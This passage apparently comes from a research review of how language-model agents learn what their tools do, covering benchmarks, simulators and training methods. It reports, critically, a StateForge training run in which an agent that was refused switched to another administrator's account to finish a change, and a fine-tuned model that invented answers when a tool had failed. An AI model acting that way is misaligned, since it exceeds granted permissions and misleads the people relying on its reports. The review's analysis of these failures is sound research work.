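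Agents may also stop exploring once they find something that works. In the games by Li and colleagues, the similarity between consecutive attempts, on a scale where 1 means identical actions, was 0.66 for agents using Claude Opus 5 and 0.54 for the top three humans in each game. After a drop in score, these humans set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39), and the agents 22% of the time (52 of 238). The researchers selected the humans by their highest score, so their higher rate is partly to be expected.

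### Drawing the wrong rule from the evidence

In one of the games, which involves combining gems, an agent fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. The agent learned between games using EvoTest, a method that rewrites its instructions after each episode. By the fifth episode, the instructions included a rule, based on that one failure, against ever fusing gems of the second or third tier. The rule also covered combinations the agent had never tried, so it prevented the experiments that could have refuted it. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 points in that episode, the same as in the previous two.

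This is a risk whenever an agent keeps only its conclusions. Li and colleagues compared EvoTest and other ways of summarising experience with giving the agent the full record of its earlier games. The best method depended on the model. For Kimi K3, the full record was best or joint best on all four measures. For Claude Opus 5, EvoTest and another method based on written reflections did better on Max and Mean. GPT-5 Mini also had a higher Max with written reflections, but its best Mean came with the full record. The full record also grows with every episode, and its oldest parts have to be dropped when it no longer fits in the prompt.

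An agent can also remember what worked without knowing why. In a game about choosing dishes for a king, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the menus changed and the king had rejected some dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and salt. To measure such differences, the researchers ran the ten changing games for ten episodes and compared them with versions that stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's learning slope fell from 4.90 in the repeated games to 2.23 in the changing ones, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51.

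A correct rule can become wrong when the tool changes. In *ScrambleToolBench*, the model Qwen 3.6 27B learned that *fn_fc40* searched for files. After the tool names changed, *fn_fc40* returned empty results, but the model assumed its search pattern was wrong and kept trying new ones when it should have suspected the tool. When random failures are added, an agent must also decide whether an error is temporary or a sign that the tool has changed. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately retried 72% of calls that had timed out, which is sensible, while the smallest GPT-OSS model retried none and tended to drop correct beliefs.

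Toh and colleagues point out that an agent could recover from drift cheaply. Suppose names 1, 2 and 3 used to read a file, list a directory and contact a machine. After the drift, the agent calls 1 to read a file, but it contacts a machine instead. That tool used to be at 3, so the agent tries 3, which now lists a directory. The directory tool used to be at 2, so the agent tries 2 and finds the tool that reads files. In the benchmark, seven names change places in a single cycle like this, so the agent never needs more than six extra calls if its records were complete and current. A task needs four tools, and the expected cost is

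$$\left(1-\frac{\binom{21}{4}}{\binom{28}{4}}\right)\times 6 \approx 4.25 \text{ extra calls}$$

where the bracket is the chance that at least one of the four tools has moved. In the four tasks after the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 more actions than the minimum. After finding a moved tool, it tried the next name in the cycle within three actions in 11.0% of cases, which is what random choice would give. More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 5 less wasteful but didn't lead it to this method.

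The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. About five of Gemini's 24 extra actions also occurred without drift, because the model was still identifying tools. It had identified only about 21 of the 28 tools when the first drift happened, so its records were never complete. Also, only someone who knows the names have traded places can be sure that the chain leads back to the missing tool. Software updates rarely swap tool names, so although the result shows that agents overlooked a pattern in this test, it doesn't show that they would recover badly from a typical update.

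### Finding a fact and ignoring it

In another of the games, the agent has to assign rooms at a haunted inn. Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not be neighbours and which could not have a certain room. It then gave each guest any room that was safe at the time, and had no safe room left for the last guest. This is a latent failure by an agent that knew the rules. In the next episode, it kept suitable rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

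Some agents ignore much more obvious information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three existing tests of software work and everyday digital tasks. In two of the tests, the agent's working directory contained a file named as the solution. In the third, AppWorld, the documentation listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The table shows how often agents came across the solution and how often they opened, ran or requested it. The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A.

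| Test | Came across the solution | Used or examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for the information they expect and fail to react to anything else. However, a model may deliberately ignore a planted answer because it regards using it as cheating. That could explain some of the gap, particularly in AppWorld, but not all of it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b followed up 18% of the solutions it discovered at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving agents an extra tool for editing files made them less likely to look at the solution. The tool seems more likely to have encouraged a familiar routine, in which the agent starts editing without looking around, than to have made the model more scrupulous.

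None of the three was a leading model in late 2026, so newer agents may do better than these rates suggest. But the rates show that an agent can read the decisive fact and still act as if it hadn't, so a log of what an agent has read is poor evidence of what it knows.

### Recording what tools do

Agents don't have to rediscover the same tools in every task. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested methods of writing better descriptions from experience. They distinguish tools that are unclear because nobody documented them from tools that are inherently hard to describe, such as a search engine. Their tests cover three kinds of tool:

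- ordinary functions with random names and little or no description;
- chess programs that suggest moves, some stronger overall and others specialised in one phase of the game;
- search engines that each cover a different, unstated subject.

Their own method, ToolObserver, lets an agent carry out tasks, then uses a language model to study the records and rewrite the tool descriptions, and can repeat both steps several times. It outperformed earlier methods by an average of 18.6%. When the agent had to learn new tools during the test itself, ToolObserver used between 3.5 and 7.5 times fewer tokens than the best alternative. For tools that stay the same across tasks, it learns from practice tasks with known answers, which a company may not have for its own software. The tests also mostly concern which tool gives the best result, and don't cover whether one call makes another impossible.

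Mao and colleagues store the tools' actual replies instead of rewriting the descriptions. For example, an agent with the tools *open(path)* and *read(handle)* may assume from the documentation that *read* takes a file name, when it takes a code that *open* returns. In their method, a model tries out the tools in a sandbox before any task and saves the replies. During later tasks, a program shows the agent up to three relevant replies at each step. The agent still has to open its own file, because a code from the sandbox won't work elsewhere.

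This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on 800 Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard tasks from 41.75% to 49.75%, with only 9% more tokens. The gain was 6.29 points in a repeat with a new set of saved replies, and 6.17 points on 400 tasks written afterwards.

The program never shows the agent replies from failed calls, to avoid encouraging it to copy mistakes. This is reasonable for learning formats, but a refusal is often the best evidence of a precondition. For example, if *edit* returns "Saved" but stops *send* from working, the agent can learn this only from the reply to a refused *send* call, which the program withholds.

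### Writing the rules as a program

An agent can also write what it has learned as code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness in which the agent writes a program that predicts the result of every action. For the record, its hypothesis about *edit* might look like this:

```python
def edit(record):
    if "open" not in record:
        return record, "error"
    return (record - {"approved"}) | {"edited"}, "Saved"
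```

The harness runs every past action through the program and reports any step where the predicted result differs from the real one. If $P$ is the program and $H$ the history of actions and results, the program passes when the set of mismatches is empty:

$$\mathcal{M}(P,H)=\{\,i : \text{the prediction for step } i \text{ differs from the result}\,\}=\emptyset$$

The agent can then search for a plan inside the program without taking any real actions. As the agent carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch. If the agent had left out the part that removes "approved", its program would predict that *edit, send* works. A recorded refusal would expose the mistake. But a program that passes every check can still be wrong about anything the agent hasn't tried, such as approving a closed record.

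The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on a coloured grid. The agent has up to seven actions and must discover what they do and how to win. The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it uses compared with first-time human players, whose score is set at 100%. On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, where it could write notes and run programs, and 99.2% in *Schema*. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%.

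The researchers then removed parts of the harness and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules written as prose, not code | 58.8% |
| No check against past results | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

These results separate inferring rules from applying them better than most of the other studies do. In one level, the agent without the search tool had understood the rules, since its program passed all 252 checks, but it planned badly and needed 233 actions where the complete version needed 65. In another, the agent that didn't stop after surprises wrongly assumed that it could refuel repeatedly at the same station. It kept following its plan for 42 actions after the first evidence against this assumption, and ran out of energy.

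Such a harness helps less when the model already does well without it. On the 21 public games of *DiG-bench*, GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort won 11 in a basic harness and 19 in *Schema*. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 in *Schema*, so the gain fell from eight games to two.

### Current scores on unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and leading systems solved it within the year. Their scores depended heavily on the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the gain from letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In August, NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it in a larger agent system.

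*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives the clearest comparison. On games that aren't public, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its reasoning between calls. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it described the games in compact logical rules, using its own shorthand. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the same kind of harness by December. The winner of the year's separate competition, whose entries had to run offline, scored 72.56%.

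Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws a stronger conclusion than these figures support. The second harness preserved the model's reasoning but didn't supply any rules, so the model still had to discover them. The lower score shows that an agent can infer a rule and then lose it between calls. A test that discards an agent's reasoning will therefore underestimate what the same model could learn about a set of tools if the harness kept that reasoning.

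The games also give more feedback than many real tools. An agent sees the whole grid after each action, so most effects are visible immediately, whereas a business system may change a dozen other fields and return only "Saved". A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent can discover rules when it can see their consequences and is free to experiment.

It is less clear how current agents would do on AutumnBench, which uses small interactive worlds and separate challenges that check what a player has learned about them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test and reported results for people and reasoning models. In September 2026, Zeng and colleagues still listed it among the tests on which the strongest models fall short of people, but they didn't run their own system on it. Their system did solve all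 the public games in *DiG-bench*, another test on that list, so people's lead on AutumnBench may also have disappeared within the year.

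## Training on simulated tools and supplying a simulator

A test score shows how well an agent acts but not why. Agents that accurately predict the results of their calls also tend to plan well, but this could be because stronger models are better at both. To find out whether knowing the tools improves an agent's actions, an experimenter has to change what the agent knows and keep everything else the same. The experimenter can train the model on the results of its calls, or give the agent a simulator to consult before it acts.

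### Learning to predict while learning to act

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. An agent that tries *edit, send* and fails the task as a result earns no reward, so it becomes less likely to try that sequence again. The log of the attempt contains the error that *send* returned, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train the model to predict that error.

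Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, train one model to do both things at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}$$

The first term trains the model to choose actions that earn rewards. The second trains it to predict the text that each call returns, given everything that has happened so far. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks as the model improves. If the model's attempts at a task earn half the maximum reward on average, $\lambda$ is 0.5. After training, the agent chooses its calls without writing out what it expects them to return.

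The model learns to predict replies, not states. If *edit* returns only "Saved", that reply doesn't show that the approval is gone. But the model predicts each reply from the whole history, so it can still learn that *send* returns an error after *edit*.

Replies also contain things that nobody could predict, such as product codes. In ordinary language-model training, a word's influence on the model's output is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so the least predictable words have the most influence. Lu and colleagues use a loss that makes the influence $p(1-p)$ instead, which reduces it from 0.99 to about 0.01 for a word with a probability of 1%. With the ordinary loss, the smallest model did worse than it had without any training in prediction.

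The tests were ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks; WebShop, a simulated shop with over 110,000 products; and questions that require a search engine. The baselines were GRPO and GIGPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that score each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, with and without the added prediction.

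| Test and model size | GRPO | GRPO + prediction | GIGPO | GIGPO + prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 77.9% | 87.6% | 90.4% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 80.6% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 60.6% | 68.6% | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.5% | 70.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
| Search questions, 3 billion | 43.9% | 44.8% | 41.2% | 44.2% |
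| Search questions, 7 billion | 47.9% | 48.8% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

To test whether the model had learned what its actions do or had just benefited from extra practice at predicting text, the researchers retrained the smallest model with the replies shuffled, so that actions no longer matched their results. With GRPO, it succeeded in 72.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 61.2% of WebShop tasks, only slightly more than without prediction training. Most of the gain therefore came from learning which action leads to which result. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between predicting and planning, because the shuffled and original versions differed only in whether actions were paired with the correct results.

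The largest gain was in WebShop, where Llama 3.2 3B rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. With GRPO alone, the model rarely earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Predicting replies let it learn even when it failed. The shuffled comparison doesn't include this model, so general practice with the shop's text may explain part of the gain.

In WebShop with GRPO, the benefit fell from 8.0 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.0 at 7 billion and 2.4 at 14 billion, so the method may add little to the leading models. The benefit also carried over better to new rooms than to a new kind of task. After training only on ALFWorld, the smallest model succeeded in 76.3% of unfamiliar ALFWorld environments, up from 66.7% with GRPO alone. In WebShop, the same model succeeded 10.8% of the time, up from 5.7% but far below the 68.6% it reached after training on WebShop.

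### Building tasks from changes of state

Training on tools requires many tasks and a reliable way to check whether the agent has succeeded. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, get both by running the tools first and writing the request afterwards:

1. They generate a simulated application with a state and a set of tools, and test that each tool changes only what it should.
2. They map which tools supply an argument or establish a precondition for others, and pick a long path through this map.
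3. They run the calls and record the difference between the first state and the last.
4. They write a request that asks for this difference, and check that the two agree.

Running *edit, approve, send* on the record makes "edited" and "sent" true and "open" false. The record is approved at both the start and the end, so approval doesn't appear in the difference between the two states. The request would therefore be only for the client to get a corrected record, and the agent would have to work out that the record needs a new approval.

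The reward for an attempt depends on the final state:

$$R = \frac{M}{N+U}$$

$N$ is the number of required changes, $M$ is the number the agent made correctly, and $U$ counts unwanted changes, with larger ones weighted more heavily. Well-formed calls also earn a small reward. The correct plan for the record scores 1. An agent that edits the record and gives up when *send* fails makes one of the three required changes and one unwanted change, the loss of the approval, so it scores 1/4. An agent that sends the uncorrected record and then can't edit it makes two of the three required changes and no unwanted ones, so it scores 2/3. The reward is higher for the mistake that can't be undone. An agent that finds the correct plan will still learn to prefer it, but until then this reward could favour sending too early.

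The training examples also include tasks whose requirements arrive in stages and tasks that the simulator disrupts. In one disrupted run, an account that the agent is about to use loses its administrator rights. The tool refuses the change under that account and then under a moderator's, so the agent finds another administrator's account and uses it to make the change. The run counts as a good demonstration because the final state is correct, but in a real company, switching accounts this way could be a serious breach. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the right state doesn't show that an action was authorised.

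The finished collection has 1,697 tasks across 544 simulated applications, with an average of 69 calls per task. The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models, first by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate successful runs, and then by reinforcement learning.

| Test | 4B: before → fine-tuned → reinforced | 9B: before → fine-tuned → reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 84.4% → 85.3% → 91.2% | 88.9% → 90.6% → 91.7% |
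| DeepPlanning, shopping | 35.8% → 42.5% → 43.3% | 40.8% → 45.8% → 46.7% |
| Berkeley Function Calling, multi-turn | 25.3% → 27.0% → 27.3% | 25.0% → 26.6% → 26.8% |

The study emphasises that its 4B model beats other models trained specifically for tool use, the best of which scored 74.8% on τ²-bench. But the starting model, Qwen3.5-4B, already scored 84.4% before this training, which accounts for most of the lead. The gains over the starting model, which range from about 2 to 7.5 percentage points, are a fairer measure of what the training added.

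Some skill therefore carried over to tests outside the training. Those tests may not have been entirely unfamiliar, because the ideas for the training environments came partly from benchmarks and the study describes no check for overlap. The gains were uneven. On tasks where a needed function was missing, the 4B model's score rose only from 13.0% to 13.5%, while the 9B model's rose from 8.0% to 14.0%. Every training task had a solution, so neither model practised recognising an impossible one.

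Practice on simulated tools can also make a model worse. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned the same 4B model on data from two similar projects. Its τ²-bench score fell from 84.4% to 74.1% with EnvFactory's data and 68.6% with EnvScaler's, and its shopping score fell from 35.8% to 11.7% and 15.0%, respectively. The amount of training differed, so the comparison can't show exactly what was wrong with that data. Even StateForge's examples lowered the τ²-bench score, to 80.2%, when the training set included only tasks with a complete request at the start. Adding the staged requests raised it to 84.9%. A model that has seen only smooth runs may learn to follow its plan instead of responding to what happens.

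### Changing the tools after training

An experimenter can test what a trained agent has learned about a tool by changing the tool and seeing what the agent can still do. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, both on 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing and calculating distances and ticket prices. On the original tools, the model answered 29.3% of questions correctly before this training, 82.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.4% after reinforcement learning.

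The researchers then altered the tools and gave the agents accurate new descriptions. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model kept at the end of training. The first four rows are averages over experiments that each changed one tool.

| Change | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A synonym replaces the name | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| A random name replaces it | 76% | 79% | 94% |
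| The old name now belongs to a different function | 71% | 61% | 75% |
| The discount in a price calculation changes | 100% | 88% | 101% |
| The same kinds of tools serve medical facilities | 91% | 72% | 96% |
| The order in which the tools depend on each other reverses | 69% | 48% | 48% |

Lv and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to the names of its tools, while reinforcement learning trains it to read their descriptions. The row for random names supports only the claim about reinforcement learning, because the untrained model lost about as much accuracy as the fine-tuned one. The evidence against fine-tuning is stronger in the next three rows, where the fine-tuned model kept less of its accuracy than the untrained one. In one run, the fine-tuned model correctly wrote that the discounted price was now 0.1 times the original, but then calculated 18.8 divided by 0.1 as 94 instead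 of 188. Dividing by 0.2, one of the old rates, gives 94.

The last row is the most relevant to preconditions. In training, the agent could get coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. Afterwards, each of these steps ran in the opposite direction, so an agent that wanted coordinates for a name had to find the phone number first. Both trained models lost more than half of their accuracy. As reinforcement learning progressed from step 40 to step 280, accuracy on the original tools rose from 54% to 91%, but accuracy on the reversed tools rose only from 37% to 44%. Most of what the model gained was therefore knowledge of one particular order, even though it could cope with new names. (The fine-tuned model's 48% is less dependable, because it had kept only 19% at the previous checkpoint.)

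An agent can thus pass a test with random names by habit, without having learned how its tools depend on each other. A test of trained knowledge should change the dependencies as well as the names. The experiment doesn't test knowledge of effects, because none of its 12 tools changes anything. Its results are also stronger evidence about these two training runs than about the methods in general. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 30 times higher than in the other run, which may have contributed to the fine-tuned model's rigidity. Results were similar when the researchers replaced the distance tool with a live mapping service and trained both models again.

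When a necessary tool had failed, the fine-tuned model invented an answer instead of refusing the task in 99.8% of cases, although the untrained model had refused in 12.2% of them. Adding altered and failed runs to the training data raised the refusal rate to 99.6%. Nearly all of this improvement came from examples of fatal tool errors, the same kind of event as in the test, so the result doesn't show that the model could work out for itself that a task had become impossible.

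### Planning in simulation before acting

An agent might not need to learn how its tools behave if something else can predict it. The foresight prompt in the kitchen tests told models to imagine the results of their actions, but a harness can also supply predictions. In *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026), an agent writes a complete plan while a second model predicts what each tool would return. The harness then runs the plan on the real tools without revising it. The comparison agent uses ReAct, a common method in which the agent makes real calls and reads each result before deciding what to do next.

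They tested three simulators and two planning methods on 24 tasks, each involving tools from two or three servers. A language model judged the results. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, five of the six combinations scored higher overall than ReAct, and the best scored 44.8 against ReAct's 36.1. The agents filled in arguments more accurately than ReAct did, but all six combinations scored lower on task fulfillment, between 31.4 and 38.5 against ReAct's 46.8. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, every combination scored below ReAct's 56.6 overall.

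Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that these scores overlook efficiency, and add a measure that rewards successful calls and low call counts. Five of the six combinations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 come out ahead on this measure. But it gives a perfect 100 to a combination that averaged only 1.12 calls per task. Tasks that draw on at least two servers should need at least two calls, so that agent probably did very little of the work. Every combination also has a call success rate of exactly 100%, perhaps because the published algorithm doesn't log failed calls.

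The lower fulfilment doesn't prove that the predictions were bad, because the agents with a simulator also lost the chance to respond to real results, and the study has no agent that plans in advance without a simulator. A simulator has no access to a live service's data, so if the second call needs an identifier that only the first can supply, the agent has to plan with an invented one. The tests leave out tools that make changes, where looking ahead would be most valuable.

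### Offering the agent an exact simulator

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed doubt about the simulator's accuracy by using an exact copy of the environment. Before each step, the agent could try an action in the copy and see the result. The four environments were a grid with holes to avoid, a house to navigate, a robot arm, and the puzzle Sokoban. The agents were nine models available in 2025 that can interpret images.

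| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

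Six of the nine models did worse with perfect predictions available, and the two small gains could be chance. Reluctance to use the simulator can't fully explain this, because Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task and had the largest drop in performance. Results fell further when the researchers made simulation compulsory. In the runs, agents repeated the same actions, planned repeatedly without moving on, and misread what they had seen.

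Part of the loss may come from the rules of the test. In the published algorithm, a simulated action uses up a turn like a real one, so an agent that simulates every action first can take only half as many real ones. Each simulation also starts from the real current state, so the agent can't try out a series of actions. With the record, it would see that *edit* and *send* each succeed, but it couldn't simulate *send* followed by *edit* to discover that sending makes a later edit impossible.

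Even so, if an agent acts badly when it has accurate predictions, better predictions won't solve the problem. The agent also has to decide which actions to try, compare the results with its goal, and stop once it has found a good plan. A harness can do some of this work. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 did better when the harness let it search its own simulator for plans, and in the ServiceNow simulation, models benefited from receiving a log of changes without having to request it.

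A low score on a planning test therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent misunderstands its tools. The experimenter can repeat the tasks after giving the agent an exact simulator, which predicts the results of whole sequences of actions without using up any turns. If the score rises, the agent had lacked predictions that it could use. If it doesn't, more training in what the tools do is unlikely to help until the agent gets better at using the information it can already get.

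## Where simulated and real tool use come apart

Researchers invented most of the tools in these tests or copied them in simplified form. Coding agents' tasks are closer to real work because the agents run on copies of real code repositories whose files and packages nobody arranged for a test. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents make calls that cannot work in the repository as it stands.

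### False assumptions in coding runs

Shan and colleagues use the term "hallucinated tool use" for a call that assumes something false about the workspace, and so has an unmet precondition. In one example, the agent tried to import *env* from a module that only contains *Env*. In another, it tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file, but the tool treated "100" as a file name, and no such file existed.

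The study used 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for programming, from a collection published in 2024. A program picked out calls that had returned an error, and two people compared each call with the state of the workspace at that moment. The last two rows of the table follow from the study's totals.

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3,560 | 838 |
| Runs with at least one false assumption | 46.6% | 32.3% |
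| False assumptions per affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Calls per run | 30 | 16 |
| Share of all calls with a false assumption | 8.2% | 6.2% |

Failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones, so they had more chances for a mistake. Per call, agents that failed were only slightly worse at knowing the state of the workspace than agents that succeeded. About 43% of the false assumptions concerned files and folders, and 42% concerned Python modules and the names inside them.

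When an agent recovered from such an error, it typically took three more steps and 22,400 tokens to get the intended command to work. In 30.3% of cases, it never tried the command again, carried on for a median of 18 more steps, and failed the task. These figures leave out rejected editor commands, which make up about half of the total. Some errors may have been harmless experiments, since running a command is a quick way to find out whether a package is installed. The count is also based on error messages, so it leaves out calls that relied on a false belief but ran without an error, such as an edit to the wrong one of two similar files.

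*StateMirror* is a program that checks a call before it runs. It works out what the call needs, for instance that a certain file exists, and looks in the workspace without changing anything. On 2,508 labelled calls, 94.0% of its warnings were correct and it caught 72.2% of the false assumptions, for an F1 of 0.82. The best of three language-model judges reached 0.60. High F1 scores are easier to get on this test because 56% of the calls were faulty. A rule that flagged every requirement it found, without looking in the workspace, scored 0.73, higher than all three judges. The better evidence comes from 385 new tasks, where errors confirmed 46 of the program's 50 warnings.

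The researchers then took 79 runs of a newer model, Qwen3.8, in which the program had found a false assumption, and continued each one with the warning delivered before the call. The agents used 11.8% fewer tokens than in the original runs, but they solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. So in coding, an agent can usually get the missing fact from the error message, though this takes longer. It can't rely on that after a call like the premature *send*, which returns no error.

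### Comparing simulated tools with live ones

The most direct way to test how well simulated scores predict performance with live tools is to run the same agents on the same tasks with simulated and live versions of the same tools. No study appears to do this for business software and report both success rates. Lv and colleagues' repeat with a live mapping service doesn't settle the question, because they also retrained the models and the tool only looked up information.

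*MCP-Persona* (2026) comes closest, although it compares replies rather than agents' scores. Its researchers recorded 50 real interactions with 14 tools from the workplace platform Lark, half of them failures. They reconstructed the state before each call, loaded it into their simulator and made the same call there. By two measures of text similarity, the simulator's replies were roughly three times as close to the real ones as those from a version written from the documentation alone. This doesn't show that the simulator changes the right records, because two systems can return the same reply and end up in different states.

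Comparing scores from simulated benchmarks with scores from benchmarks that use real tools can't isolate the effect of simulation, because the tasks differ too. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which covers 604 tools from 32 applications, argues that mock tools leave out many difficulties of working in unpredictable environments. That is plausible, but agents could also score lower on its tasks because the tasks are harder.

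Simulated and real tool use also differ in which tools they involve. *GTM* (2025) compared the tools in a public marketplace with the ones its researchers had used to train a simulator, and found an overlap of a little over 20%. The real tools outside the overlap were mostly connections to particular platforms such as Slack and GitHub, utilities for managing servers, and services related to AI models. Researchers can simulate some of these with enough work. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiVerse*, built working imitations of 35 services, including Slack and GitHub.

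Robotics researchers have made the paired comparisons that are missing for software tools. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews several. One simulator that generates video of a robot's actions had a correlation of 0.989 with its comparison measure. Another had a correlation of 0.86 with the real performance of the strongest control program across different kinds of unfamiliar conditions, but it underestimated the robot's success rate. A simulator can therefore show where an agent will struggle without accurately predicting how often it will succeed.

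The same review describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated runs with a few real ones to estimate real performance. The simulated runs make the estimate more precise than the real runs alone would, but only if their results predict the real ones well. The method could suit software tools that offer a test account, because a few dozen paired real and simulated runs would show whether thousands of simulated ones are informative.

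### Faults that change a score

Without such comparisons, the next best option is to check the simulated test for known faults. Each fault in the table can change an agent's score even if the agent's knowledge stays the same.

| Fault | Effect on the score | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A language model plays the tools and gets the state wrong | Either way | Make the same calls in a program and compare the states |
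| The rules leave out delays, permissions and other users | Usually raises it | Add one of these to some runs of the same tasks |
| Replies explain more than real ones do | Raises it | Repeat the tasks with replies worded like the live service's |
| The simulated user volunteers facts or makes mistakes | Either way | Score the user separately, and repeat some tasks with people |
| The checker passes an agent that does nothing | Raises it | Score an agent that does nothing |
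| The checker rejects valid work | Lowers it | Replay known solutions, and inspect tasks that every model fails |
| The harness helps or hinders the model | Either way | Use several harnesses, with several runs in each |
| The model recognises the test | Unknown | Vary the signs of a test and keep the task the same |

### Language models as simulators

Writing a program for every tool takes time, so some researchers have a language model write the tools' replies instead. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models can do this. The test used 400 calls from 167 small applications whose tools are ordinary programs, so running the program gives the right answer. Each model received the state before the call, the call and the tool's code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state.

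The models left the state alone on 99–100% of the 100 calls that should change nothing. The table shows the results for the 300 calls that change something. The last column comes from a repeat in which the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Reply exactly right | State exactly right | State exactly right, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 81.7% | 21.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
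| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.7% | 10.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.3% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 21.3% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 17.3% | 19.7% |

(Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 have low scores for replies largely because they left off the formatting around the message.)

An exact match is a harsh standard because some calls record the current time or create a random identifier, which no model could predict. Among calls that change at least three things, such values occur in 23–28% of the failures. But even if we drop those failures, the six models with published figures still get the state wrong on 75–90% of the remaining calls. These models were given the code, whereas Gupta and colleagues' models had to guess the rules.

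One call checks a one-time password and should update five fields. Six of the seven models wrote the correct reply, but none got all five fields right. Three of them updated the same three fields and left out the field that marks the check as passed. Models did better when a call made many similar changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

These errors can raise or lower an agent's score. Suppose a model simulating the record replies "Saved" to *edit* but doesn't cancel the approval. The plan *edit, send* will then work, and an agent that doesn't know the rule will pass. A simulator can also invent a rule. Four models refused a call that submitted three valid wildlife sightings. Three rejected ordinary latitudes as invalid, and the fourth rejected the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Such a refusal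 could make an agent fail even though its call was correct.

Reading the replies won't reveal most of the forgotten changes. For four of the models, the reply was exactly right in 50–64% of the cases where the model got the state wrong after a call that changes at least three things. Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct state before every call. In a longer run without that help, each error would carry over to the next call.

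Training helped a little. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on similar predictions got the state exactly right on 27% of the calls that change something, compared with 23% for the best of the other models without reasoning. For a test of preconditions and effects, a program should hold the state, though a language model can still be useful for writing the text of an email or a customer's complaint.

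### Simpler rules and more helpful replies

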